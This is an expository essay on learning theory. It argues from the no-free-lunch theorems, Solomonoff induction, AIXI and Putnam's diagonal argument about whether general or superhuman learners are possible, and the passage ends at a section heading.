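The no-free-lunch theorems apply to evolution too. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers. Every day the creatures all face one input, and only those whose function leaves that number unchanged survive. The inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. If the original population contained all functions in equal shares, 1 in 19 of the remaining creatures will survive a new input on the fourth day, exactly the rate expected by chance. Selection on the earlier inputs has not made the survivors better prepared for a new one. It would have if simple functions had been more common at the start.

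### From the theorem to "no general intelligence"

François Chollet, creator of the Keras machine-learning library, used the theorem to argue against an intelligence explosion in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". An intelligence explosion is very rapid recursive self-improvement, starting from an AI slightly better than people at solving problems in general. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has predicted such a process since the 1990s, quotes the essay at length in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). Chollet wrote that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence" and that we know this "for a fact" from the no-free-lunch theorem, since no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. On his view, intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem. He argued that humans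 are specialised in being human, just as octopuses are in being octopuses, and doubted that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. If so, there is no general ability that successive AIs could keep increasing.

That last step is weak even if everything before it is true. Designing AI systems is a specific problem, so an AI that was good at it and at little else could still design an AI that was better at it.

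Chollet was more careful in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) than in his 2017 essay. He noted that the theorem treats every possible problem as equally likely, whereas the tasks that matter in our universe come from a specialised environment with particular laws of physics. He then asked whether human intelligence would extend to every task in that universe. If it would, reverse-engineering the brain might be the shortest route to an AI with the same range. If it covers only tasks that matter to humans, AI research has no such fixed goal. Intelligence tests can't decide between these possibilities, because their designers include only tasks that people can do. This is a better question than the one in the 2017 essay, but the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't help to answer it.

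Goldfeder and colleagues, who include Yann LeCun, argue mainly from examples that human intelligence is specialised. Walking and seeing are hard for computers but easy for people, because humans evolved those skills over a very long time. In chess, Magnus Carlsen represents the peak of human adaptation, yet it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better. They conclude that he is good only by human standards, and that people can't adapt well to many tasks they didn't evolve to do. They say people overlook this because they can't see their own blind spots.

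LeCun's own explanation of the chess example undermines it. According to The Decoder, he said on a podcast that people "suck" at chess because exploring a tree of possible moves takes more speed and memory than they have. A defender of the strong claim expects better machines to add speed and memory, so the example supports the view that the difference is one of quantity.

Losing to a chess program also doesn't show that a player is less general than the program. Chollet pointed out in 2019 that a person can use general abilities such as planning to learn chess, but a program can play it without them. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, neither the program nor the knowledge behind it carried over to anything except similar board games. In his reply to LeCun, Demis Hassabis was less struck by how well Carlsen plays than by the fact that people whose brains evolved for hunting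 and gathering invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747. People also wrote the programs that beat Carlsen, so in Bostrom's terms superhuman chess was within our indirect reach.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with a finite supply of energy will do better if it devotes that energy to a limited set of tasks, because the share for each task approaches zero when the energy is spread over infinitely many. They present this as another way of putting the no-free-lunch theorem, but it is a separate argument, since the theorem would hold even if energy were unlimited. It also assumes that every task needs its own share of energy in advance. But learning to read helps with thousands of tasks, and a learner can wait until a task turns up before using energy on it. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves recommend building systems that adapt quickly to new tasks, which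 is one way to handle more tasks with a finite supply of energy.

The dispute is partly about the word "general". Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general with universal intelligence. As Goldfeder and colleagues interpret these terms, a universally intelligent system acts intelligently in every computable environment, while a generally intelligent one could adapt to any computable task given enough time and resources. They say people meet neither definition but can accomplish or quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things". That is enough to make people general learners in the sense used here, which only requires being able to learn in many domains they weren't built for.

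Hassabis's claim is much stronger, since it covers everything computable, but the averaged theorem doesn't refute it. He assumed that the learner has enough data, and the theorem concerns only performance on inputs the learner hasn't seen. In the world of 19 numbers, a learner with enough data has seen all 19 outputs and can remember them. This defence works only when the number of inputs is finite, but Gordon Belot's theorem in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* concerns data that never end.

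Neither man has changed his view much since. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* reports that, around the time of Google's 2026 developer conference, Hassabis thought artificial general intelligence was possible within five years and LeCun was saying that current AI isn't intelligent.

### Is the average relevant?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson dismissed Chollet's use of the theorem in a remark that Yudkowsky quotes. He considered the theorem trivial because it proves only that no method beats blind trial and error on randomly chosen problems. He thought citing it was an unpromising way to start an argument about the limits of AI.

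Applying the theorem to specialists makes Aaronson's point clearer. If we average over every possible way of assigning wins and losses to chess positions, Carlsen is no better than a child who has just learned the moves at judging a position he hasn't seen. If this average showed that general intelligence doesn't exist, it would also show that skill at chess doesn't. Carlsen's skill is real because the rules of chess produce one particular pattern of wins and losses, and his training has suited him to that pattern.

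Yudkowsky worked out a similar reply with coins. One very narrow rule always gives heads a probability of 73%. It is perfect for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time and bad for most others. *Laplace's rule of succession* is more flexible. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next flip a probability of heads equal to

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

It begins at 50%. After four heads and no tails it gives tails a probability of 1 in 6, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives heads about 2 in 3. Log loss makes it possible to compare the two rules with a third that always says 50%. Over 200 flips, their total losses in bits are:

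| Rule | 146 heads, 54 tails | 14 heads, 186 tails | 100 heads, 100 tails | Heads-tails-tails, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Always 73% heads | 168 | 358 | 234 | 282 |
| Laplace's rule | 172 | 78 | 204 | 188 |

Laplace's rule loses only about four bits more than the narrow rule on the coin that suits the narrow rule best, and 280 bits less on the second coin. In the last column, Laplace's rule learns that a third of the flips are heads but ignores their order, so it keeps losing almost a bit per flip. A person would soon spot the pattern and lose almost nothing after that. Solomonoff induction would also learn patterns too complicated for a person to notice, provided a short enough program could produce them.

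Yudkowsky therefore puts these predictors in an informal order, from the 73% rule through Laplace's rule and people to Solomonoff induction, with each doing well in a wider range of the environments our world is likely to produce than the one before. This order doesn't contradict the theorem. Averaged over all possible sequences of 200 flips, no rule beats always predicting 50%. But Laplace's rule loses less than three bits more than that on average, which Yudkowsky calls "not all that expensive", and it can learn any bias the coin might have.

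He answered the octopus example in the same terms. The part of the brain that controls movement might be like the 73% rule, unable to learn to move any other body. Or it might be like Laplace's rule with 72 heads and 26 tails already counted, which also starts at 73%, but a thousand flips of a coin with a different bias would change its estimate. He thought the answer hardly mattered, because people can use the rest of their intelligence to drive cars, fly aeroplanes and walk on the Moon. They manage on the Moon because regularities they know from Earth still hold there. In a universe where past measurements of an electron's charge didn't help predict the next one, they would fail, and so would every other learner.

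This is a convincing answer to Chollet's 2017 essay, though it relies on knowing roughly what our world is like. It also supports ranking one learner above another only when the gap between them is large. Two learners with different strengths may have no clear ranking.

The coin example also bears on whether a higher kind of mind could exist. Laplace's rule could never learn to predict the repeating pattern, however much data it had, because it records only the totals of heads and tails, not their order. If the rule counted as a general learner, the human ability to see the pattern would count as a transcendent capacity. So one predictor can surpass another in kind, and the averaged theorem doesn't rule this out. Whether any mind could surpass people in the same way depends on how much more information than two totals people can take in.

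### Betting on simple patterns

Lattimore and Hutter (2011) formalized the reply in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*. They objected to the assumption that all functions are equally likely. Under this assumption, even if the sky has been blue for a thousand years, it is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. They replaced the assumption with the Solomonoff prior, which gives more probability to functions that a short program can compute, and asked whether some learner would then do better than chance.

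A learner can beat chance if wirings with shorter descriptions are more probable. Suppose a box has a million buttons, each wired to give red or green, and somebody has pressed all but three. If every pressed button gave red, eight wirings still fit. One is "all red", which has a short description however many buttons there are. Descriptions of the other seven must also specify which of the last three buttons give green, and the probabilities of these wirings shrink towards zero as the box gets bigger. If the box is big enough, the learner should therefore bet on red. If some of the pressed buttons gave green, the learner can use a fixed guess for the remaining three, either always red or always green. The average errors of these two guesses add up to 100%, so one of them is wrong at most half the time. The learner does better than chance in the first case and no worse in the second, so it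 beats chance overall.

Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak". It shows only that the advantage isn't zero, and the whole advantage comes from one very dull pattern. They also point out that a learner doesn't always gain an advantage when some problems are more likely than others. Other mathematicians had found such distributions in which certain symmetries make every learner do equally well.

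To do much better than chance, a learner with a sound preference for simplicity also needs the right examples, and thinking longer doesn't make up for a badly chosen sample. Lattimore and Hutter describe a method that chooses the simplest function consistent with its data. They test it on the sixteen four-digit binary strings, from 0000 to 1111, where the correct label for each string is its first digit. If the learner sees the labels of only the first eight strings, which are all 0, the simplest guess is that every label is 0, and that is wrong for the other eight. If coin flips decide which labels it sees, it will probably find the rule. Lattimore and Hutter prove that choosing examples at random makes their method work well on every problem with enough structure, although no computer can carry out the method exactly.

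The advantage also exists in search, but it may be small. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) contains a proof based on needles in haystacks. Suppose one of a million places contains a prize. Some places have short descriptions, such as "the first one", but there aren't enough short descriptions for all of them, so at least one place needs a program of 19 bits or more. A prior that favours short programs makes the prize more likely to be in an easily described place, so a searcher should look in those places first. After that, finding a place empty helps very little in locating the prize.

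### Do real data and real learners share the bias?

A preference for simple patterns only helps if the world contains them. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues tested this in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2024). They first released the experiments in 2023, and the models they used are now old.

Goldblum and colleagues first measured how far the labels in real data can be compressed. If somebody assigns labels to pictures at random, no code can shorten the list of labels by much. With ten kinds of picture, each label takes about 3.3 bits. But if a neural network can predict the labels, a much shorter code is possible. The sender transmits the network, plus a few extra bits wherever its prediction was poor, and the receiver reconstructs every label. Goldblum and colleagues included the network's own bits in the total, so a network that merely memorised the labels would not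 have shortened the code. The total was still far below the length of the plain list for two standard collections of pictures and for most of the data tables they tried. These labels therefore almost certainly did not come from the uniform distribution in the theorem.

They also proved their own no-free-lunch theorem, which connects learning to compression. If the labels are random, then with high probability no classifier can reduce its total loss by much more than the length of its own program. A classifier can store a few of the labels in its program, but random labels have no pattern for it to learn.

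Goldblum and colleagues next tested whether neural networks favour simple patterns even outside the domains they were designed for. They took tables of data on matters such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, turned each column into a pixel, and gave the resulting images to networks built for recognising pictures. The networks still learned, even though neighbouring pixels were unrelated, and their solutions were simple enough for the researchers to prove limits on how often they would be wrong about new cases. The researchers also measured the probabilities that the language model GPT-3 assigned to various sequences of numbers. It strongly favoured sequences that short formulas generate, and larger versions did so even more. Untrained language models with random settings had a similar bias.

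Training can't explain that last result, so part of the bias comes from the network's design. Ebtekar and colleagues cite later work suggesting that this happens because many different settings of a large network compute the same function as some much smaller network. Settings chosen at random are therefore more likely to compute simple functions than one might expect. They add that nobody yet knows whether this amounts to a preference for all short programs. They also reject the common explanation that neural networks work because they can approximate any function. Histograms can do that too, and flexibility alone leads to overfitting.

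However, the datasets weren't a fair sample of the world, because people collect and publish data when they expect to find something predictable in them. Much of the world may be unpredictable to any learner. But the experiments do show that many problems people care about share a kind of structure that one type of learner can exploit. This is enough to rebut the argument that, because of the theorem, each problem needs its own specially designed learner.

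### Where the bias comes from

These experiments can't justify the preference for simplicity without further assumptions, because they are also past experience. A learner that expects future problems to have simple structure because past ones did is already assuming that problems resemble one another, and it can't take that for granted under the corollary about learning how to learn.

Philosophers knew of this difficulty long before Wolpert. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that we can't use induction to prove that the future will resemble the past, since induction assumes it. Nelson Goodman added in 1955 that we must also choose in which respects the future will resemble the past. Both of the rules for the numbers 0 to 18 imply a resemblance. Under one, the next number stays unchanged, as the first three did, and under the other, it obeys the same cubic formula as they did.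 *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) concludes that any procedure for choosing between such assumptions has assumptions of its own. On this view, the reply that the theorems lose their force under reasonable assumptions is correct but not enough.

What counts as simple also depends on the language, so calling the favoured assumption "simplicity" doesn't settle the matter. Ebtekar and colleagues note that one can describe any set of initial preferences as a preference for short descriptions by designing a code that gives the shortest words to the favoured cases. In a language with a single symbol for the cubic rule, that rule would be simpler than leaving every number unchanged. They propose preferring methods that are *accessible*, meaning that a short program can produce them from the information and tools already available. This explains why we don't start with the cubic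 rule, since nothing we have singles it out, but the learner still starts with a preference for accessible methods.

No actual learner has to start without a bias. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that the first living things had one because of how molecules behave. Molecules can form simple circuits, so functions that such circuits can compute would have been common from the beginning. Evolution could then build on that bias, and people inherited the result. AI systems get their initial bias from the engineers who build them.

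A self-improving system therefore can't acquire its first bias by learning, but it can improve the bias it has. A learner that begins with even a slight expectation that problems come in families would, after seeing a thousand straight lines, expect another and need less data for each new one. The corollary doesn't guarantee that this will work, but it doesn't guarantee everyday predictions either. A system that improves itself relies on the same sort of assumption as a person who expects bread to be nourishing again tomorrow.

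The theorem also doesn't support the claim that people have already reached the upper limit of intelligence. Averaged over all possible problems, no mind can outperform ours, but ours can't outperform random guessing either. Once some problems are more likely than others, learners usually stop being equal, and those best suited to the actual mixture of problems perform best. Evolution suited human brains to a mixture that contained no quantum theory or protein folding. A mind with a different bias might need far less evidence than we do in such fields, and the averaged theorem gives no reason to think that our bias is the best available.

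## What universal induction guarantees

To find out how much a mind with a better bias than ours could gain, it helps to look only at how much better some learners predict than others. A learner that follows every possible rival at once can keep its regret against each one small, meaning it does not predict much worse than any of them. This is the strongest mathematical form of the evidence claim.

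### Hedging between predictors

In the earlier coin example, Ann always gives heads a 50% chance and Bob gives it 99%. Suppose a third person, Eve, doesn't know which of them to trust. She gives each a weight of one half and forecasts the weighted average of their probabilities, so her first forecast is 74.5% for heads. After each toss, she multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to the result, then rescales the weights to add up to one. After ten heads in a row, Ann's weight is about 0.1% and Eve's forecasts nearly match Bob's.

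After a hundred tosses, Eve has lost only about one bit more than the better of the two, whether all the tosses were heads or half were tails. She couldn't have known in advance which of the two would do better.

Eve's forecast is a *mixture*. A mixture can have any number of members, even infinitely many, as long as their starting weights add up to no more than one. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, proves in two lines that no member can get far ahead of it. Let P(x) be the probability that the mixture gave to the whole sequence x, which is the product of its probabilities for the separate outcomes. Let Pᵢ(x) be the same for member i, whose starting weight is wᵢ. Then

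P(x) = w₁P₁(x) + w₂P₂(x) + … ≥ wᵢPᵢ(x)

log₂(1/P(x)) − log₂(1/Pᵢ(x)) = log₂(Pᵢ(x)/P(x)) ≤ log₂(1/wᵢ).

The first line holds because none of the other terms can be negative. The left side of the second line is the mixture's total regret, meaning its total loss minus the member's. So the total regret against a member with weight w is at most log₂(1/w) bits. That is one bit for a weight of one half, as in Eve's case, and about 20 bits for a million members with equal weights. The bound holds for sequences of any length, even if an adversary chooses the data.

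These guarantees don't conflict with the no-free-lunch theorems, because a small regret doesn't mean a small loss. If the data are fair coin tosses, the mixture loses about one bit per toss, and other predictors can do better only by luck.

### Every program at once

Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 to take all programs as hypotheses, and Leonid Levin later made the idea rigorous. In Solomonoff induction, a program that is n bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, the chance that n coin tosses would spell it out. No program may be the beginning of another, so that the weights add up to at most one. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, see this as combining Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the facts with William of Ockham's preference for the simplest.

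A program n bits long has a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so the bound log₂(1/w) is n. The total regret against any program is therefore at most its length in bits, plus a constant that depends on the universal machine. No computer can carry out the method exactly, and Sterkenburg doubts that it is even a useful ideal, but the bound still shows how little a rival method could gain if computing time were unlimited.

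If a 50-bit program can produce the heads-tails-tails pattern that defeated Laplace's rule, Solomonoff induction loses at most about 50 bits on it, whether there are 200 flips or 200 billion. If it always guesses the more probable outcome, it also makes at most about 50 wrong guesses, because each wrong guess means it gave the actual outcome a probability of 50% or less and so lost at least one bit.

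How much this matters depends on the amount of data. Suppose a rival takes 200 bits to describe, about as many as 25 characters of text, and always predicts the next of a series of yes-or-no outcomes correctly and with certainty. The rival loses nothing and the mixture loses up to about 200 bits, which spread out as follows:

| Observations | Mixture's average loss per observation, at most | Average probability it gives to the actual outcome, at least |
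|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.67 bits | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.067 bits | 95.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.0067 bits | 99.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0002 bits | 99.99% |

(The averages in the last column are geometric.) The rival's advantage is negligible over a million observations but may be decisive over 300. If the mixture is predicting whether each of 300 patients will respond to a drug, it may do well, but the bound doesn't rule out about 200 wrong guesses, when tossing a coin would produce about 150. Over 300 observations, the bound is useless against a rival that takes more than 300 bits to describe, since always predicting 50% limits the loss to 300 bits.

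A learner doesn't necessarily incur this penalty again for every new problem. Ebtekar and colleagues compare a learner that treats all its problems as one long sequence with one that starts afresh on each problem and keeps the earlier ones only as background information. If a 200-bit method works on a thousand problems, those 200 bits count only once in the lifelong learner's guarantee. The other learner has a separate guarantee for each problem, and the 200 bits count in every one, so its guarantee for the total is a thousand times weaker. The advantage of starting afresh is that the learner gives more probability to surprises. After a very long run of zeros, the lifelong learner is almost certain that the next digit is a zero, while the other still gives a one a real chance.

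### The choice of universal machine

A program's length depends on the machine that runs it. The *invariance theorem* limits how much this matters. If U and V are universal machines, there is a constant c such that every string x satisfies

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c,

where K_U and K_V are the Kolmogorov complexities on the two machines and c is the length of an interpreter that lets U run V's programs. If the interpreter takes 10,000 bits, changing machines can add at most 10,000 bits to the complexity of a string, which hardly matters for a string of a billion bits. The regret bounds also change only by a constant.

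But the constant depends on the pair of machines, and for a given string it can be arbitrarily large. Suppose a machine prints a particular string of a billion random digits whenever a program begins with a 1. When a program begins with a 0, the machine drops the 0 and runs the rest as an ordinary universal machine would. This machine is also universal, and the string's complexity on it is one bit. The theorem still holds because the constant includes the length of an interpreter for this machine on an ordinary one, and that interpreter must contain the billion digits.

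The order in which we choose the machines and the data therefore matters. Sterkenburg points out that if we fix two machines first and then let the data grow, the complexities per symbol converge. If we fix the data first, the difference between its complexities on two machines chosen afterwards "can be literally anything". With 300 observations, we can get almost any predictions from Solomonoff induction, including bad ones, by choosing a suitable universal machine. So the method has a bias, like any other learner. Enough data can overcome this bias, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a human lifetime supplies enough.

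Rathmanner and Hutter consider the rigged machines a "philosophical nuisance", since nobody could build one that favours a complicated string without knowing the string. They suggest treating a machine as natural if it has a short interpreter on an agreed reference machine, but concede that there is no agreement on which machine that should be. Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) describes Markus Müller's attempt to do without a reference machine. Müller imagined machines simulating one another at random, with short interpreters more likely than long ones. He looked for a stable distribution that would show which machines are favoured overall, but no such distribution exists.

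### A rival's advantage is information

Ebtekar and colleagues account for what the learner already has by giving the universal machine a second input tape, which can hold the learner's own code, its stored files and a snapshot of the web. They call this tape an oracle, but it only stores data and doesn't decide which programs halt. Using a long program from the tape adds little code, because a short instruction can fetch it. The tape can also hold an interpreter for a more suitable computer or programming language, so the choice of the underlying machine matters much less.

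The tape also allows a sharper bound. A rival's code may be millions of bits long, but most of those bits may have nothing to do with the data. What counts is the *algorithmic mutual information* between the code and the data, which is how many bits shorter the description of the data becomes when the code is available. Write q for the tape, p for the rival's code, x for the data and L for total log loss. Ebtekar and colleagues measure the length of a description by the loss of the universal predictor itself, so the mutual information is

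I(p : x) = L(universal predictor with q) − L(universal predictor with p and q).

Their theorem states that

L(universal predictor with q) − L(rival) ≤ I(p : x) + c,

where c depends only on the reference machine. The proof is short. If the universal predictor has the rival's code on its tape, it can do about as well as the rival, because one of the programs in its mixture is "run that code". So the rival can't be further ahead than the universal predictor would get by reading the code. That distance is the mutual information.

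In the cipher example from the beginning, suppose a spy has stolen the key and a codebreaker with unlimited time has not. Both know English, and each predicts the coded message letter by letter. The spy's program contains the key, which takes about 88 bits to specify, so the codebreaker can lose at most about 88 bits more than the spy, however long the message is. Shannon estimated that the solution becomes unique at about 27 letters, which is roughly when the message itself has supplied those 88 bits. After that, the spy has almost no advantage. Adding a billion random digits to the spy's program wouldn't change the bound, because they don't help predict the message.

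A companion theorem states that no short program can create such information for a rival. Suppose a program r bits long reads the tape, uses any number of coin tosses and writes the code for a new predictor. On average, that code will contain at most r bits of additional information about the data, again plus a constant. The chance of exceeding this limit by k bits is at most 2⁻ᵏ, which is about one in a million for 20 bits.

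Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate the point with Borges's Library of Babel, which contains every possible 410-page book. A short program could print the whole library, including a book that accurately reports next year's news. But the directions for finding that book would be as long as the book itself.

The same limit applies to a human engineer if everything her brain does is computable, because she too is following some procedure that starts from the information she has. If the universal predictor has that information on its tape, she can't be expected to design anything that predicts much better. Neither can a system that rewrites its own code, unless it also collects new data. A general learner therefore gains almost nothing from another's cleverness once it has the other's information and unlimited time to use it.

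It isn't always obvious which inventions count as information. Nobody in 1960 had thought of the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that with infinite computation, perhaps even Plato could have found it by searching for good predictors. They leave open how much of the design follows from the task of predicting language and how much is historical accident. By contrast, no amount of thinking in 1960 would have revealed future fashions in art and politics, or what a new telescope would detect.

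The theorem also covers rivals with infinitely long code, including one that carries a complete table of which programs halt. The theorem counts this table as information, even though no computer could have produced it, but doesn't measure how useful it would be. Another result in the same paper limits the table's usefulness when a computable random process generates the data. For a coin that lands heads 73% of the time, no forecast does better on average than giving heads a 73% chance, even with the table. For any such process, Solomonoff induction comes within n bits of the best possible average loss, where n is roughly the length of a description of the process, so no rival, computable or not, can beat it by more than n bits on average.

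Ebtekar and colleagues put less weight on this second result because the real world may have no short description, in which case n could be enormous. Their main theorem makes assumptions only about which rivals anyone could build, not about the world.

### The price in time

The theorem does not account for computing time. An approximation of universal induction can run all programs in parallel and give each n-bit program a 2⁻ⁿ share of the computing time. A 200-bit rival then gets about one part in 10⁶⁰. The universal predictor needs at most about 200 bits of extra evidence to catch up with this rival, which may be a few minutes' worth of data, but the approximation needs roughly 10⁶⁰ times as much computing as the rival. If the rival's program is already on the tape and a 30-bit instruction can fetch it, the factor falls to about a billion. This is one reason being told a good method can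 be so valuable, even to a learner that would eventually have found it.

So the theorem supports the evidence claim for an ideal learner, but it doesn't support the time claim. It also doesn't show that people are close to the ideal. A person may learn far less than the universal predictor from the same data.

### From predicting to acting

Log loss also makes the task easier, because it lets a predictor hedge. A learner that assigns 50% to each digit loses one bit whichever comes next. If it must instead name the next digit and scores only when it is right, an adversary who knows its guesses in advance can make every one wrong. On the same data, either "always 0" or "always 1" would be right at least half the time. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that their bound fails here, since both rivals are very simple and have no special information. They doubt that such a sequence would arise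 naturally, and an adversary could construct it only by knowing the guesses of a predictor that no computer can run.

Actions pose a more serious problem because they affect what the learner observes. Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff induction to actions in 2000 with an ideal agent called AIXI. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It keeps a weighted mixture of all computable environments and updates the weights as Solomonoff induction does. It always takes the action with the highest expected total of future rewards, with distant rewards counting for less. Like Solomonoff induction, AIXI cannot be run on any real computer.

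AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but not necessarily what would have happened if it had acted differently. Leike and Hutter use this gap to construct a *dogmatic prior*, a set of starting weights that can keep AIXI following almost any rule of behaviour.

Suppose the rule is "always play the left-hand slot machine". Leike and Hutter add an environment that looks normal as long as the agent obeys the rule. If the agent ever disobeys, every reward from then on is zero, which they call hell. Suppose this environment has about 99% of the weight and the ordinary mixture has about 1%. While the agent obeys, both make the same predictions, so no observation can change their weights. The agent therefore continues to believe that disobeying has about a 99% chance of leading to hell. Even if disobeying earned the maximum reward of 1 under the ordinary mixture, its expected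 value would be only about 0.01. The agent will obey as long as it expects more than that from obeying. If the left-hand machine pays out 5% of the time and the right-hand one 90%, the agent may never try the right-hand one.

The same starting weights would barely harm a predictor. The ordinary mixture still has about 1% of the weight, so by the mixture bound the dogmatic prior adds fewer than eight bits to the total loss. A predictor sees the next digit whatever it predicts, so it can correct its mistakes, but an agent that never pulls the right-hand lever doesn't find out that it was wrong. More computing power wouldn't help, because AIXI already has as much as it needs, and neither would running longer under the same rule. But if someone forced the agent to pull the lever once and it received a reward, that would refute the hell environment.

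*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) contains a more general version of the proof. It pairs each ordinary environment with a twin that is identical until the agent breaks the rule, and gives the twin far more weight. The proof works even when the agent's list of possible environments doesn't include the mixture itself.

A bad prior can severely harm an agent's performance. Leike and Hutter consider an agent that earns a reward for each digit it predicts correctly. If AIXI's prior enforced a rule that gets only every third digit right, AIXI would do worse than an agent that guessed at random. They also describe an *indifference prior* for an agent with a fixed lifespan. This prior scrambles the effects of the agent's actions so thoroughly that the agent expects the same reward whatever it does.

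These results also affect attempts to rank minds. Shane Legg and Hutter defined intelligence as the average reward an agent earns across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the test and the agent use the same universal machine. But Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI built on another machine can score almost as low as any agent can. Conversely, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum if the test's machine is chosen to favor it. A claim that an agent has reached the top of this scale therefore means little unless someone justifies the choice of machine.

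Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, but requiring a short interpreter may not exclude them. For the slot-machine rule, the rigged machine can run ordinary programs with about seven extra bits. An interpreter that runs the rigged machine's programs on the ordinary machine needs little more than a description of the ordinary machine and the rule, and the rule is very short. So a machine that gives a bad prior for action can be simple, unlike the one with a billion random digits built in.

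How much a bad prior matters depends on whether mistakes are reversible. Leike and Hutter note that the problem disappears in environments where the agent can always get back to any earlier situation, as long as the agent plans further and further ahead over time. No experiment can trap the agent permanently in such an environment, so an agent that knows this has no reason to avoid experimenting for fear of being trapped.

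Elsewhere, the usual remedy is to make the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current weights and acts for a while as if it were the real one. In the slot-machine example, about one pick in a hundred would come from the ordinary mixture, so the agent would probably try the right-hand machine eventually. Another method, BayesExp, comes close to the best possible reward on average over time in every computable environment, whichever universal machine is used. Leike and Hutter warn that this guarantee is weaker than it sounds. An agent can satisfy it by falling into a trap where no action makes any difference, because no agent could do better from inside the trap. BayesExp must also take exploratory actions that it rates as very likely to greatly reduce its reward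 or be extremely dangerous, and in some environments those ratings will be correct.

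## Why no computable learner is universal

Solomonoff induction predicts almost as well as any program could, but no computer can run it. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that no program, however much time and data it gets, can learn every pattern that a computer can generate. This limit also applies to programs that approximate Solomonoff induction.

Putnam was criticising Rudolf Carnap, who had tried to turn inductive reasoning into a formal logic. According to *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2019), Putnam thought Carnap was aiming for a "universal" learning machine, one that would eventually pick up every computable pattern. The machine would also have to be computable itself, because otherwise nobody could use it. Putnam showed that no machine can meet both conditions.

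### Putnam's diagonal argument

Take any program that reads a sequence of bits and, before each new bit, gives one probability to 0 and another to 1. Anyone with a copy of the program can construct a sequence that defeats it. At each step she runs the program on the bits so far and chooses a next bit to which it gives a probability of one half or less. At least one of the two always qualifies, since the probabilities add up to one, and if both do, she chooses 0. Writing p for the program's probability, she picks the next bit x so that

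p(x | bits so far) ≤ ½, and therefore loss = log₂(1/p) ≥ 1 bit.

She followed a mechanical rule, so the sequence is computable. Another program can follow the same rule, compute each bit in advance and predict it with certainty, so it loses nothing. The original program loses at least one bit at every step, or at least 1,000 bits after 1,000 steps. It would have done no worse by ignoring the data and always predicting 50%.

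Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument, after a proof in which Georg Cantor wrote sequences as the rows of a table and changed every entry on the diagonal to produce a sequence that matched none of the rows.

Laplace's rule of succession is easy to defeat. It starts by giving heads a probability of 50%, so let the first flip be heads. The rule then gives heads a probability of 2/3, so the next flip is tails. That brings the rule back to 50%, and the cycle repeats, so the sequence alternates between heads and tails forever. Over 1,000 flips, the rule loses about 1,005 bits, even though the pattern is easy to spot.

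Adding randomness to a computable predictor doesn't make it universal, as Shane Legg explains in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). Someone can run the predictor enough times to estimate how likely it is to guess 0 or 1, then make the less likely guess the next bit of the sequence. The predictor does no better than random guessing on a sequence built this way.

### Always an upgrade, never a last one

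The obvious repair is to mix Laplace's rule, in equal shares, with its rival, a program that is certain the sequence will run heads, tails, heads, tails, and so on. On that pattern the mixture loses at most one bit in total, which is a real improvement over Laplace's rule alone.

But the mixture is also a program. It gives the first flip a 75% chance of heads, so the sequence built to defeat it begins with tails. That rules out the alternating program, which gave heads a probability of 1, and leaves only Laplace's rule in the mixture. The sequence continues heads, heads, tails, heads, tails, repeating the earlier alternation from the third flip on. The mixture loses at least one bit on every flip.

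Gordon Belot shows in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* how to extend a learner to cover an infinite list of patterns at once, provided a single program can generate them all. His learners predict the next bit outright and succeed if they eventually stop making mistakes. The new learner starts with the old method and, after each mistake, switches between that and following the first pattern on the list that fits the data so far. If either approach would eventually be right every time, the switching stops, so the new learner can learn everything the old one could and everything on the list. But there are still patterns it can't learn. Putnam, whom Belot quotes, concluded that "there cannot exist a cleverest learning machine".

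This result doesn't by itself refute the reach claim, because the proof assumes that the learner gets no outside help. Programs count as data, so a general learner given the program for one of these sequences could predict that sequence perfectly. But no finite amount of data can remove every blind spot, because the learner and its new data together make another program, and somebody can construct a sequence that defeats that one. So no single missing ability is beyond a general learner's reach, but no computable learner ever has all of them.

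The same goes for people if brains are computable. Someone with a perfect simulation of a person's brain could in principle write a sequence of heads and tails that she would predict wrongly every time. That wouldn't make the simulator a higher kind of mind. Belot points out that every learner has an "evil twin" that always makes the opposite guess, and the two never learn any of the same sequences. The twin succeeds where the learner fails without having any insight that the learner lacks.

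Systematically adding such rivals to the mixture also makes it drastically slower, even though, as Ebtekar and colleagues note, the rival needs only about as much computing as the original. The expanded mixture still faces another rival against which its regret has no limit.

### How rare success is

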